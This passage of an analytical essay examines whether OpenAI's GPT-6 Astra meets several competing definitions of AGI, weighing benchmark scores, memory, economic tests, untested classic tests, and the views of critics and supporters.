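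Faisal reports that by December the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with an adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness. Faisal calls it the first model to reach 100%, which is true only if we don't count Nvidia's result with Claude and added tools. With the standard harness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher, at 81.2%. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one.

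These results make it hard to say that ARC-AGI-3 singles out Astra. If nearly perfect play with an adapter were enough for AGI, Gemini 4 Argon would presumably qualify too. Fable 5.2 would have a better claim than either version of Astra if the standard score were the criterion. The later result is also little evidence for the September claim, because GPT-6.2 Astra is a different model.

### Does a notebook count as memory?

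The second definition requires a test score on each of ten abilities. The newest model in the scores published with *A Definition of AGI* in October 2025 is GPT-5, which scored 57% in total. Given its results on the games, Astra would surely beat GPT-5's seven out of ten for on-the-spot reasoning, but the definition requires a measured score, not a prediction.

Long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero, would probably be the most disputed mark. The consultancy Forrester thinks Astra learns during a session, but that "the learning dies with the run" (*AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*). OpenAI has partly addressed this in Codex, its coding software, where Astra can keep notes after it runs out of room for the conversation and search earlier parts of the conversation for details missing from its notes.

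Hendrycks and colleagues might well treat this as a contortion, in which a system uses one ability to cover for the lack of another. Brockman took the opposite view in the Stratechery interview, arguing that what matters is whether a system can learn from you and adapt to your needs, and that whether it stores its memories in a scratchpad or in the model itself is a detail.

He seems right about what matters, but the standard is demanding. An assistant who has worked with someone for a year knows hundreds of their preferences, most of which neither of them wrote down. A fair test would give Astra several months of real work with the same person and then check how much it had learned. OpenAI's launch results include no such test. Astra did score 96.3% or more on retrieving details from very long texts, but finding a passage in a long document is a much smaller achievement than learning a job.

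### Scores for work

The economic definition requires a comparison with people, and most of OpenAI's launch results don't supply one. Its three most relevant scores were:

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 41.4% | 18.1% | 26.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam (long digital projects) | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |

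The OSWorld score is for a subset of tasks that work without Internet access, and it includes partial credit, so Astra may have fully completed well under 72.6% of them. Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for Sol. Astra improved most on AutomationBench, where it more than doubled Sol's score but still earned less than half of the marks.

None of these percentages measures a share of the economy's work. The 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam does not show that the model can do "most economically valuable work", because the exam's tasks are not a representative sample of what people do for pay. OpenAI also did not list human scores for comparison. A score of 59.3% would be superhuman if skilled people scored 50% on the same tasks in the same time, but poor if they scored 95%.

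OpenAI's GDPval benchmark compares models with professionals, but the launch results gave no GDPval figure. TechRepublic called this an odd omission for a company whose president was announcing the AGI era. OpenAI may have left it out because GPT-5.2 Pro had already won or tied 74% of its comparisons by February, leaving little improvement to report. Still, GDPval was the most relevant measure under OpenAI's own Charter, although even a perfect score would have covered only digital tasks.

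The best outside evidence about Astra's work came later, when Epoch AI tried to automate its own office and all of Astra's work needed revision or was unacceptable. The table marks new mental tasks as "not met" because the strictest definition requires reliability across the whole range, and Astra clearly failed at ordinary office work. Epoch is one unusual workplace, so these failures don't show that Astra fails at *most* desk work. A defender could reply that Epoch's standards are high and its tasks specialised, and this entry is probably the most debatable in the table.

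Astra wasn't ahead on everything OpenAI reported. When both models could use tools, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and Astra scored 57.2%. Fable 5.1 led 65.7 to 61.2 on a broad index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anyone who thinks Astra's breadth made it the first AGI would have to explain why Fable 5.1 wasn't one already.

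### Tests that nobody had run

A week after the launch, AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed since Turing. It observed that no test is generally accepted, and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several of the proposed dimensions of intelligence.

For both Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the review could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test asks whether a system can originate something that its designers can't explain from its design. It may be too easy now, since the designers of large neural networks can seldom explain in detail how their systems produce anything. The review also lists the coffee test, the robot student test and Nilsson's employment test. OpenAI's launch results don't cover any of these, and every score is for work that a system can do on a computer.

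Astra could probably pass the imitation game, since GPT-4.5 had already fooled most judges in a short version of it. New models usually keep the abilities of old ones, but a model trained to be open about what it is might be worse at pretending to be human. Testing Astra for an hour or two with determined judges would cost little compared with training it, and would show whether it can pass.

The physical tests are different because nobody has good grounds to guess how Astra would do. It could in principle control a robot, and might do it well. But only results from a robot controlled by Astra would count, and the company published none, so the table doesn't mark Astra as failing these tests.

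### A proof by another model

Within days of the two men's statements, OpenAI disclosed its Navier–Stokes proof. An internal model more capable than Astra had found the proof, and Astra had only put it into checkable form. The timing made it easy to mistake the whole achievement for evidence supporting the claim about Astra.

The review rightly avoided this. If a student writes up a professor's proof so carefully that a computer can verify every line, the student deserves credit for real skill, but not for finding the proof. Crediting Astra with something an older, weaker model had done would be less of a mistake, because new models usually keep the abilities of old ones, while there is no reason to expect a weaker model to have the abilities of a stronger one.

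OpenAI's Charter uses the plural "systems", so the company could count everything its models do between them, but it would then no longer be claiming that Astra is an AGI. If the real candidate is the internal model, the public can't yet assess it, because outsiders have seen one of its results and not the system.

Astra does have mathematical results of its own. For more than a decade, the best known result on small gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra helped to lower it to 186. Astra also improved a bound on unusually large gaps, in a term nobody had been able to change for over 80 years. Very few people could match these results. But they are in the one field where a computer can check the answer, which is where we would expect such a system to do best.

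### What critics and supporters made of it

Gary Marcus accepted on launch day that Astra looked like a genuine advance, but he expected "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world and complained that enthusiasts had received early access while sceptics hadn't. He was much harsher after Huang's post. Forrester quotes him as writing that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus was right about the definitions. His complaint about evidence is fair as a criticism of the post, but there was evidence elsewhere, some of which he had praised three days earlier.

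Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it worked faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first part is a weak objection to calling Astra an AGI, because a system that could do *everything* Goertzel can do would have a strong claim to human-level intelligence, even if it could do nothing more. His remark about creativity is more relevant, but we can't tell from one user's impression whether Astra is less creative than an ordinary person or only less creative than Goertzel.

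Johnson doesn't think Astra is an AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it against. But that is a reason to call the claim undecided rather than false. Several of the definitions are also clear enough that running the tests would settle whether Astra meets them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas dates AGI to the first large language models, which came several years before the September announcement.

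Forrester made the most interesting argument in favour, because it had published its criteria in August 2025, thirteen months before applying them. It defined AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. It judged that Astra had reached "competent" AGI, the first of four stages. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, for instance, Astra wrote its own software libraries on its own initiative. Forrester accused Marcus and others of moving the goalposts by demanding feats closer to superintelligence. That criticism has some force against the bet between Marcus and Brundage, in which eight successes would have to include at least two feats that almost nobody alive could manage.

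But Forrester's criteria aren't necessarily right just because it wrote them down early. Its first stage requires only effective action within a specific domain and under close supervision, which is hard to reconcile with either "general" or the autonomy in its definition. Forrester said Astra was "just barely" over the threshold for two of the three abilities, and it called collaboration "the thin leg". Forrester also judged Astra against the criteria itself, and it sells companies advice on preparing for AGI.

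In October, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that independent researchers and benchmark creators thought Astra's record scores relied on heavy prompt optimisation. This doesn't fit the ARC-AGI-3 result very well, because the foundation ran both versions itself and the adapter mainly let Astra remember its own reasoning. The criticism could be true of other benchmarks. OpenAI ran most of them in its own research environment and reported the best score at any level of effort. An outside evaluator could check by rerunning those tests with plain instructions and one effort level chosen in advance.
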